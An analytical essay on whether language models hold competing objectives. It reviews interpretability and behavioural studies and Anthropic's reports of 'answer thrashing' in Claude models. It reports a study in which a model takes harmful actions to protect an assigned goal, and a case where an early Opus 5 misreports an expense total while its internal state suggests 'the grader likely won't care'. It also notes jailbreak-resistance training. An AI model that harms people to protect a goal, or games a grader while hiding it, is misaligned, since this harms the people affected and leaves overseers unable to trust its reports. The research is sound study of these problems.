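The network with one weight could not bring both losses to zero because it gave the same output to every prompt. If we add a second weight, v, that counts only on chat prompts, the output is w for maths and w + v for chat. With w = 1 and v = 4, both losses and all the slopes are zero. The gradients no longer conflict because the network can give different outputs for maths and chat.

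Language models can often do the same. A competition problem looks different from a request for a poem, so a model can learn to be terse and exact with one and expansive with the other. Where the prompts would otherwise look alike, developers can add a signal. NVIDIA trained its model to solve some problems in a low-effort mode, in which the reward depended on the answer's length as well as its correctness. The model can therefore tell from the mode whether long or short reasoning will get more reward on the same maths problem.

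This resembles Kokotajlo's if-else compromise, which involves no inner conflict as long as only one disposition is active at a time.

Animals can't separate their needs like this, because their bodies need food and safety all the time. A hungry animal that sees food in an open field with a hawk overhead is hungry and afraid at once, with no cue that only one of the two matters now. A model in training usually encounters its rewards one prompt at a time, so having 147 reward environments is very different from having 147 drives.

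Some environments do bring these demands together by scoring one answer on several qualities, as in the earlier example of the coding agent. But they combine the scores into one number, so training also teaches the model how to trade the qualities off, much as the homeostatic formula did for hunger and thirst.

Conflict is most likely where situations overlap, especially if they rarely or never overlapped in training, like the robot's two lights. With 147 environments, there are 10,731 possible pairs. Most probably never clash, but developers can't write training tasks for all the pairs that might. Within an hour, an agent on a long job may have to write code, follow a company's rules, read a web page that contains hidden instructions and keep an impatient user informed.

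Nemotron 3 Super, for example, had two environments for safety training. One discouraged the model from refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The other trained it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it should refuse. NVIDIA made the second environment harder by using a program to rewrite its prompts until they worked on an early version of the model. The model can distinguish plain cases, but a good jailbreak looks like a harmless request, so the two environments reward opposite responses to prompts that are hard to tell apart.

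A user who says they are a chemistry teacher might ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Parts of this request resemble those the model was rewarded for answering in one environment, and other parts resemble those it was rewarded for refusing in the other, so both tendencies may become active. NVIDIA's examples include a partial solution for mixed requests, which is to answer the harmless part and ignore the rest. If the model has learned this well, it may resolve the conflict as easily as the shopper chooses a cheese. If the tendency to refuse stayed active and kept affecting the answer after the model had begun to help, the model would be more like the dieter. Researchers can check which of these happens only by looking inside trained models.

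## Whether trained models carry competing objectives

When a model that has learned both to help and to avoid harm refuses a request, the text of the refusal doesn't show whether the two objectives competed. The model may have learned that avoiding harm comes first in such cases, with nothing in it still favouring helping. Or one part of it may favour helping but be outweighed by another part.

### A test for conflict inside a model

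Two hypothetical networks each produce a score of 1, where a positive score means refusing and a negative score means helping. In the first, a single part contributes the whole +1. In the second, one part contributes +3 and another contributes −2. Switching off the single part in the first network leaves a score of 0, so it has no preference. Switching off the +3 part in the second leaves −2, so that network now helps.

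Conflict inside a model therefore requires separable internal causes that push one output in opposite directions at the same time. A model with a settled ranking of values has no such causes, or at least none that act once the ranking applies. Silencing the brain region behind the mice's lever-pressing habit was a test for separable causes of this kind.

The dieter's kind of conflict takes more than opposing causes. A spreadsheet that subtracts costs from income has opposing causes, and so does an agent that adds up the values of a food learner and a water learner and walks straight to the water. But the dieter's craving still influences the dieter after the decision. A language model writes one token at a time, so the equivalent would be a losing cause that stays active after the model has settled on an answer and still changes what it writes.

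Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, offer a way to measure part of this. They told models, for example, that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital of France. To find out how strongly each answer was present at a given point in the reasoning, they copied the model's internal state into a second run of the same model, which had to describe whatever that state represented. They then checked whether the description mentioned Paris or New York. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the shares of the network's layers in which each answer turns up, then

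conflict = φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

Two answers that each appear in 60% of the layers give a score of 0.36. If one appears in 90% and the other in 10%, the score is about 0.02.

The researchers then amplified the answer the model had not chosen. In Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, this shifted the final balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Some answers were strongly present during the reasoning but left no trace in the final output.

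This is good evidence of opposed causes inside a model, but neither cause is a drive. One answer came from training and the other from a false sentence in the prompt. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines inconsistent facts stored in a model's weights and suggests that distinct circuits may encode them and cause the conflict. Contradictory training text could produce such circuits without any rewards. Opposed causes in a model are therefore not enough to show that it has competing objectives.

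### Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for competing objectives in the networks that grade answers during training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.13 if the preferred answer is 2 points ahead.

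Tanwar and Atanasova used a public collection of such pairs, with one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. They trained some reward models on each part alone and others on both. They did this three times for each of six networks, which varied in size and type, for a total of 54 models, none with more than 1.7 billion weights.

The mixed models often did worse than the specialists on the specialists' own ground. XSTest, a set of requests that either deserve a refusal or only sound as if they do, shows what the mixed models gained in exchange. These are the average shares of pairs that each kind of model judged correctly:

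| Training | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The specialists hardly distinguish between the two kinds of request. One prefers nearly every refusal and the other nearly every answer, so each averages a little over 50% across the two columns, while the mixed models average 75%. The mixed models score lower than each specialist in its own column partly because they do distinguish between the requests.

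Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons tied to each objective by running each specialist on its own kind of data and taking the 10% of neurons with the highest average activity. Half of all the neurons in either the helpfulness or the harmlessness set were in both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

They then switched off neurons by setting their activity to zero. Without its harmlessness neurons, the harmlessness specialist lost 12 points on harmlessness tests and gained slightly on helpfulness tests. Without its helpfulness neurons, the helpfulness specialist lost 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on harmlessness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and inhibits the other.

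Switching off the harmlessness neurons may have weakened the model's preference for refusals without releasing any preference for helping, which would be a simpler explanation for much of this pattern. On XSTest, the change lowered the harmlessness specialist's accuracy from 98.7% to 71.2% where refusing was right, and raised it from 5.8% to 32.8% where answering was right. Both figures moved towards 50%, the score expected from guessing. The reward scores also clustered closer to zero afterwards, as would be expected if the preference had only weakened.

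Only the mixed models could contain a conflict. Switching off the neurons common to both sets lowered their accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons tied only to harmlessness lowered it by 1.2 and 0.8 points, respectively. Switching off those tied only to helpfulness lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 0.8 points and didn't change it on harmlessness tests. If a separate helpfulness part had been reducing harmlessness, removing it should have raised accuracy on harmlessness tests.

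The shared neurons matter most, but they could help both objectives in the same way. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this by replacing the activity of these neurons in a mixed model with their activity in one specialist, and then in the other. They scored each comparison +1 if the two replacements changed the model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, which corresponds to opposite effects in about three out of four cases, while randomly chosen neurons averaged +0.38. On helpfulness tests the difference nearly disappeared, with averages of −0.04 for the shared neurons and +0.09 for the random ones.

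This is why Tanwar and Atanasova describe the problem as interference between overlapping circuits. Helpfulness and harmlessness require different activity from the same neurons, so training on both forces a compromise. But a neuron has only one level of activity at a time. The opposing pushes in this experiment came from two other models, each trained on one objective, and the mixed model received them one after the other. In this respect the mixed model resembles the couple's thermostat. The study shows what the objectives competed over, but not that two causes still oppose each other in the finished network.

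The compromise may also reduce performance less in larger networks. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model scored about 6 points below the specialists' average on held-out pairs at 135 million weights, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. The three GPT-2 models showed no such trend.

The same overlap exists in models that write text as in reward models. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate helpful and harmless versions of three language models with about 7 billion weights each. About 15,000 neurons were important in both versions. In all three models, copying these neurons' activity from the helpful version into the harmless one made its answers more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction did the reverse. Again, the opposing activity came from separate versions, so the result better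 explains why developers have trouble getting both qualities at once than what happens inside a model that has both.

### Reading the balance between two values

A model trained to respect many values might have a separate internal quantity for each of them, or one quantity that decides most cases. Che and Wu (2026) give some evidence on this in *Constitutional Value Potentials*. They wrote 379 requests that set two values against each other. For example, a request for instructions on knocking down a wasp nest at home sets helpfulness against harmlessness. In most tests, they instructed the model to put one value first, and a second version of the instruction reversed the order. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored each response from 0 to 100 for how well it preserved each value. The margin is the difference between the two scores.

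Che and Wu predict this margin from the model's internal state. In the simplest version of their method,

predicted margin between values i and j = (λᵢ − λⱼ) × z

where z is the position of the internal state along one axis that all the values share, and λ is a fixed number for each value. Suppose λ is 0.5 for honesty, 0.2 for privacy and −0.7 for helpfulness. The margin is then 1.2z for honesty over helpfulness and 0.9z for privacy over helpfulness. Subtracting these gives 0.3z for honesty over privacy, so the method can make a prediction for a pair it has never had any data on.

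The tests covered ten values, sixteen pairs of those values and five models: Qwen2.5 in three sizes, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. For pairs left out of the fitting, the method compared a response that kept the stated priority with one that broke it, and ranked the two correctly 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. It worked best on pairs that included helpfulness or autonomy and less well when both values were protective, such as fairness and privacy. When fitted on fewer pairs, it put honesty and privacy in the wrong order.

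The outcome was partly predictable before the model wrote anything. For three pairs in the Qwen models, this time with training data from the same pair, a reading at the end of the prompt ranked responses correctly 79% to 88% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for a program given only the text of the prompt.

Che and Wu also changed the outcome by holding Qwen2.5-7B's position on the axis at a fixed high or low value while it wrote its answer. Across eight pairs, moving from low to high changed the margin by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, using directions derived without data from the pair being tested. A direction fitted to the pair itself changed the margin by 59.0 points, and a random direction changed it by 3.2.

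The shared axis seems to run mainly from doing what the user wants to protecting someone. This looks more like a single variable than ten separate drives, at least in these fairly small models. But the method would miss opposing causes if they existed. A margin of 1 could be 5 minus 4 or 1 minus 0, as with the two networks that both scored refusing at 1. With a single axis, the strengths of all the values are multiples of the same z, so the method can't represent two values that become active independently. Steering along this axis changes behaviour, but Che and Wu say that identifying the mechanism the model itself uses would take further causal tests.

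### How much depends on the way of asking

Two behavioural studies from 2026 found that models' priorities change a great deal with the prompt. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 1,440 questions about twelve pairs of opposed values. One question was about a government plan to monitor all data to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. GPT-4o used a six-point scale to score how strongly each response expressed a value.

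The models' priorities in these cases differed from their answers to an abstract questionnaire. Tradition and benevolence became more important in all ten models, and conformity became less important in nine. When a prompt demanded an immediate and binding choice, security became more important and pleasure less important in all ten.

Assigned roles had the largest effect. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, models expressed a value more when they had to argue for it than when they had no assigned side, and less when they had to argue against it. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max normally ranked power ninth and tenth out of ten values, but put it first when told to live by it. These shifts are weak evidence about the models' own priorities, because a model can express an assigned value without holding it. Some evaluations were harder to change. None of the ten models judged self-direction or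 universalism (concern for all people and for nature) negatively on balance, even when invited to criticise them.

A subtler test changes only the task, not the model's role. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make over 1.2 million choices between two options, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task affected the choices far more than rewording the question did. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes held, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A model that treats one life in one region as worth two in another might treat it as worth five when writing a different kind of text.

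In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B, now a fairly old model, a goal that it could protect only by doing something harmful. They posed the same 94 conflicts in several ways.

| How the researchers posed the conflict | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| Short scenario, answer with one of two labels | 37.5% |
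| Short scenario, describe the next action | 47.8% |
| Short scenario, act through a software tool | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, model has to work out the option | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, model also has to find the facts | 2.8% |

In 84% of the runs behind the last figure, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. It took the harmful action in roughly one in six of the remaining runs, so the figure doesn't establish a firm commitment to avoiding harm.

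Priorities that change with the situation can be mistaken for conflicting ones. Kokotajlo's careerist also has different priorities in different situations, but is not torn in any of them. These three studies all infer preferences from the model's outputs, so they cannot show whether a new prompt changes the relative strength of two active tendencies or replaces one tendency with another.

### Torn, or trading off?

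Jaipersaud and Creager also examined how a goal and a harm combine. They asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be worse to commit, and used the answers to place 14 goals and 18 harms on separate scales. They then predicted its choice in all 252 combinations with

preference for the harmful action = a + b × importance of the goal − c × severity of the harm

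where a, b and c are constants. This accounted for 56% of the variation in combinations left out of the fitting, compared with 23% for the goal alone and 30% for the harm alone. Letting a goal's effect depend on which harm it was paired with raised the figure only to 59%.

Importance and severity therefore push the choice in opposite directions, and their effects are roughly additive. We would expect this if separate parts of the network represented the goal and the harm and the network summed them, but also if a single part had learned the whole trade-off. The same problem arose with summed Sarsa learners, because their choices match a single learner's.

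Another of their experiments is closer to the dieter's situation. The model chose between the harmful action and refusal with a single token, then had to act through a tool. The researchers inserted each choice as if the model had made it, including choices it would almost never have made. Jaipersaud and Creager estimate that the model took the harmful action 3.4% of the time after an inserted refusal and 98.1% of the time after an inserted harmful choice. These rates varied very little with how strongly the model had favoured the other option.

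If a friend orders a salad for a dieter, the dieter may still want the cheese. In this model, by contrast, the overruled preference had almost no effect on the next step. That counts against lasting conflict, but only in a narrow setting. The action came immediately after the choice, and the model may mostly have been keeping its transcript consistent. In a longer task, the old preference would have more chances to return.

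So far, the evidence better fits a single policy that trades off values than drives in tension. A model with such a policy may still waver between two principles because it has correctly learned its developers' written rules, which are inconsistent. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values, and found that some principles in the rules contradict each other or leave the answer open. Responses broke the rules 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where the models disagreed most.

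But these studies would probably have missed a conflict like the dieter's if one were there. None of them found both a part that favours helping and a part that favours refusing in the same chat model, showed that both were active on one request, and then tracked the losing part after the model had settled on a response. The best candidate so far for such a conflict is a Claude model that switched back and forth between two answers.

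### The comparison with people

People's priorities also depend on circumstances. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that merely interacting with a language model temporarily shifts people's values towards more personal concerns. Unstable priorities therefore don't distinguish models from people, and they don't cause people's inner conflict.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with survey answers from about 95,000 people. Each model's answers varied when the researchers repeated their questions, but stayed close to a stable centre. In 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of any national group of people. This compares one model with a whole country, where people can disagree deeply with each other without having any inner conflict, so it doesn't show that models are more unified than individual people.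 A fairer comparison would put the same questions to one person many times.

Time pressure gives a more direct comparison, because it can bring out habits that people normally suppress. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues applied pressure only through a prompt describing an emergency, which didn't limit how much computation the models could do before answering. A closer equivalent would be to cut a model's reasoning short and check whether the same rejected answer kept coming back.

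People can also report a craving that never affects what they do. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether models have comparable access to their own states. After seeing 30 examples, a model had to classify the strength of one of its competing answers as low, medium or high. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and they predicted their own states better than another model's. They appear to have some access to their own states, but at that accuracy, a model's report that it feels torn would be weak evidence that it is.

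## Answer thrashing in Claude models

In February 2026, Anthropic published an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the right answer to a geometry problem and then kept writing a wrong one. The problem asked for the area S of a triangle. The model had reduced it to −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but it wrote 48.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes parts of the reasoning. The model checks the multiplication and gets 24, but then gives 48 as its answer. It writes that it keeps writing 48 by accident, then writes 48 again. It corrects itself in capital letters, suggests that a demon has possessed it, and writes that it will accept 48 and move on, then takes that back. Finally, it writes that it will type 48 because its fingers are possessed. Its final response derives S = 24 and then gives the area as 48.

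Anthropic calls this answer thrashing. Its researchers found it while reviewing training data and had already seen it in the previous model, Opus 4.5. They didn't see such distress in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and they don't expect it to be common outside training.

Whenever the model spelled out the multiplication, it got 24, but it still wrote 48. Its reasoning had settled the question, so it wasn't just unsure like the shopper with two cheeses.

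### Where the 48 came from

Training compares a model's answer to a maths problem with a label, the answer recorded as correct. The label for this problem was wrong, so the model earned more reward for 48 than for 24. Anthropic thinks this created a conflict between a memorised answer and correct reasoning. It often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels.

One bad label can have a strong effect. Suppose GRPO compares 16 attempts at the problem, and 15 correctly answer 24 while one mistakenly answers 48, matching the bad label. The attempt that answers 48 gets an advantage of 3.87 and each correct attempt gets −0.26, so training strongly favours whatever produced the mistake.

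Training could have made 48 more likely in two ways. It could have damaged the model's multiplication, but that would have reduced reward on many other problems. Or it could have tied 48 to this one problem without reducing reward elsewhere. The second way leaves the model with sound arithmetic and a memorised answer that contradicts it. If the reward depended only on the final answer, as it often does in maths, an attempt that derived 24 and then answered 48 would have received full reward, so training would not have pushed the model to make its working and its final answer agree.

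Evidence from inside the model supports the idea of a memorised answer. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept or push the output in a certain direction, and an attribution graph estimates which features contributed to a particular output. Anthropic used one to trace the model's "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, which describes a model's internal state in words. For a token in the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48".

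The model therefore had 48 in some form before it had calculated anything. An arithmetic error can't explain that, or why the model returned to 48 after every correction.

This is closer to the dieter's conflict than what the studies of helpfulness and harmlessness found. Something separate from the reasoning favours 48 and keeps affecting what the model writes after the reasoning has reached 24. But the internal evidence comes from one transcript and covers only the side favouring 48. The evidence for 24 is the written reasoning. Manusky and colleagues silenced the region behind the mice's habit, but Anthropic doesn't report switching off the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then write 24.

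The transcript may also have prolonged the conflict. A language model generates each new token based on the text so far, and it tends to continue patterns in that text. After ten 48s, an eleventh may be more likely, whatever caused the first. Researchers could test this by deleting the earlier 48s and letting the model continue.

### How common it is

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview estimated that thrashing appeared in roughly 0.01% of that model's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. The rate for Opus 4.6 would then be about 0.03%, or one transcript in 3,000. Even at the lower rate, training with 4,096 answers per step, as NVIDIA did, would produce an episode every two or three steps.

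Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the answer it intended. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as a blank list.

The estimate covers only conflicts that show up in the text. It would miss a model that had the same bad habit but had memorised 48 so thoroughly that it wrote that answer without disputing it.

Mythos Preview also sometimes thrashed over variable names in code, repeatedly writing one name in place of the intended one. Wrong labels therefore can't be the only cause of thrashing, and Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can produce it.

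Since then, Anthropic has focused on broader measures. In May, it reported sustained uncertainty and outbursts of swearing in Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning during training. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, described less uncertainty but more outbursts. Anthropic was still unsure of the root cause of the outbursts.

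Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) don't mention answer thrashing in their accounts of behaviour during training. They do report how often a model commits to an answer and changes its mind at least ten times. The rate for Opus 5 never exceeded 4% of sampled transcripts, while the rate for Opus 4.8 exceeded 10% early in training. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of the models compared.

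Those figures also include cases of real uncertainty, so they can't show whether thrashing has stopped. In one example, Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and changed its mind 30 times before choosing one. Its outbursts look much like those of Opus 4.6, but it had good reasons for both answers, so it was more like an exhausted shopper choosing between products than a dieter resisting food.

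Anthropic estimates that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1% of the distress that Mythos 5.1 expressed in training. The rest occurred on tasks that were difficult or hard to verify. If wrong labels count as broken tasks, conflicts like the one over 48 account for very little of the model's expressed distress.

### Signs of panic

A feature that represents panic and anxiety was active when Opus 4.6 thrashed. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, roughly 15 times the estimated rate of thrashing. Many of the other cases were long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress. Another feature, linked to frustration, was active in some thrashing episodes, but also when there was no competing answer and the model was stuck on an integral that kept reducing to I = I.

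Anthropic studied Mythos Preview with probes that measure how strongly a model's internal activity matches particular emotion concepts, and averaged the readings over 40 thrashing episodes. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed and returned to normal when it recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite.

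The readings follow the episodes closely, but they may reflect repeated failure more than conflict. In another case, a software tool that Mythos Preview needed returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. Activity for "desperate" built up over those attempts, although the model had only one aim. Anthropic also warns, in discussing Opus 4.8, that such probes respond to surface wording, and thrashing transcripts contain a lot of angry language.

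### One objective was enough

A single scoring rule was enough to produce the thrashing over 48, without several drives. The rule rewards answers that match the label, so it strengthened correct reasoning on most maths problems and a memorised 48 on this one, where the label was wrong. The model then had a habit and a line of reasoning that favoured different answers, much as a habit and a plan can conflict in an animal. This is good evidence against the claim that an agent trained on a single objective can't have inner conflict.

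The wrong label made the training objective inconsistent, which is hard to avoid in a large collection of problems. The label could be considered a second reward, because it rewarded something the other labels didn't. But the memorised 48 concerned only one problem, whereas a drive such as hunger favours many different actions in many situations. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether broad, lasting motives such as helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in the same way.

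A correct label would probably have prevented this conflict. Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion during Mythos Preview's training to find and fix badly framed tasks. Better labels wouldn't prevent every case, though, since the model also thrashed over variable names.

### Comparison with weakness of will

Answer thrashing has much the same structure as human weakness of will. Like a smoker who has decided to quit but lights a cigarette anyway, the model reaches a judgement and acts against it while still holding it. At one point it proposes to accept 48 as the answer and move on, much as people give in when they are tired of resisting.

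The model also takes sides in its text, as people do, presenting 24 as its own answer and blaming 48 on a demon. In an interview before release, one instance of Opus 4.6 described thrashing as a case in which something outside the model's reasoning overrides its computation. But the memorised answer was stored in the same network as the arithmetic, and training had produced both. The model wouldn't need anything like Byrnes's Approval Reward to disown that answer, because it learned from a great deal of text in which people blame their mistakes on something else.

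The main difference is that the smoker wants the cigarette, whereas nothing in the transcript suggests that 48 attracts the model or that writing it brings any relief. In this respect thrashing is more like writing last year's date in January, a slip that comes from habit rather than temptation and that most people wouldn't call weakness of will. But thrashing is more persistent than an ordinary slip. Someone who notices the wrong date can usually correct it at the next attempt, while the model failed repeatedly even though it was attending to almost nothing else.

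The two cases also differ in what counts as success. The answer 48 was wrong by the model's own reasoning but correct under the training objective, because the label was 48. In principle, the model could have given that answer on purpose to satisfy the grader. But the oracle's description of a standard answer fits memorisation better, and nothing in the published excerpts suggests that the model was trying to satisfy the grader.

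### How far to trust the model's words

A plan's absence from a model's text is only weak evidence that the model had none, because written reasoning can leave out what matters. Anthropic examined an early version of Opus 5 with a tool that translates internal states into short descriptions. While checking expenses in one task, the model found that two rules applied to the same receipt. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The tool's descriptions at that point included "the grader likely won't care". The final report counted the receipt twice without noting the overlap, and the visible text never mentioned a grader.

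In the thrashing transcript, the model correctly says that it keeps writing 48, which any reader can check, but it is wrong about the reason. It mentions an accident, a demon and fingers it doesn't have, but in the published excerpts it never suggests that it has memorised the answer.

The calmer account from the interview sounds much more like a report of weakness of will. The instance spoke of "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it", and called this a candidate for bad experience if the model has experiences at all. But Anthropic had shown some of the instances it interviewed drafts of the system card or of its guidelines for Claude, so this one may have been interpreting a description of thrashing. Either way, it couldn't have remembered the episode, because a new conversation contains none of the reasoning from a training transcript.

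There are broader reasons to be cautious about what Claude models report about themselves. Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview probably can't observe its own states reliably. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed the same model, found that its stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on another Claude model, argues that the model answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them.

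The models often express such doubts themselves. Opus 5 cautioned in 96.9% of its interview responses that its self-reports were unreliable, and in 74.1% it added that training might explain its positive answers. Anthropic agrees that training could distort the answers, but suspects that the second warning may itself come from training data that discusses the problem.

The two answers contradict each other in the output, and the feature that favoured 48 was active before the reasoning began. This evidence for a conflict over 48 doesn't depend on the model's account of what it was like. The evidence for distress is weaker, because it relies on angry text and on internal measurements that may partly reflect that text.
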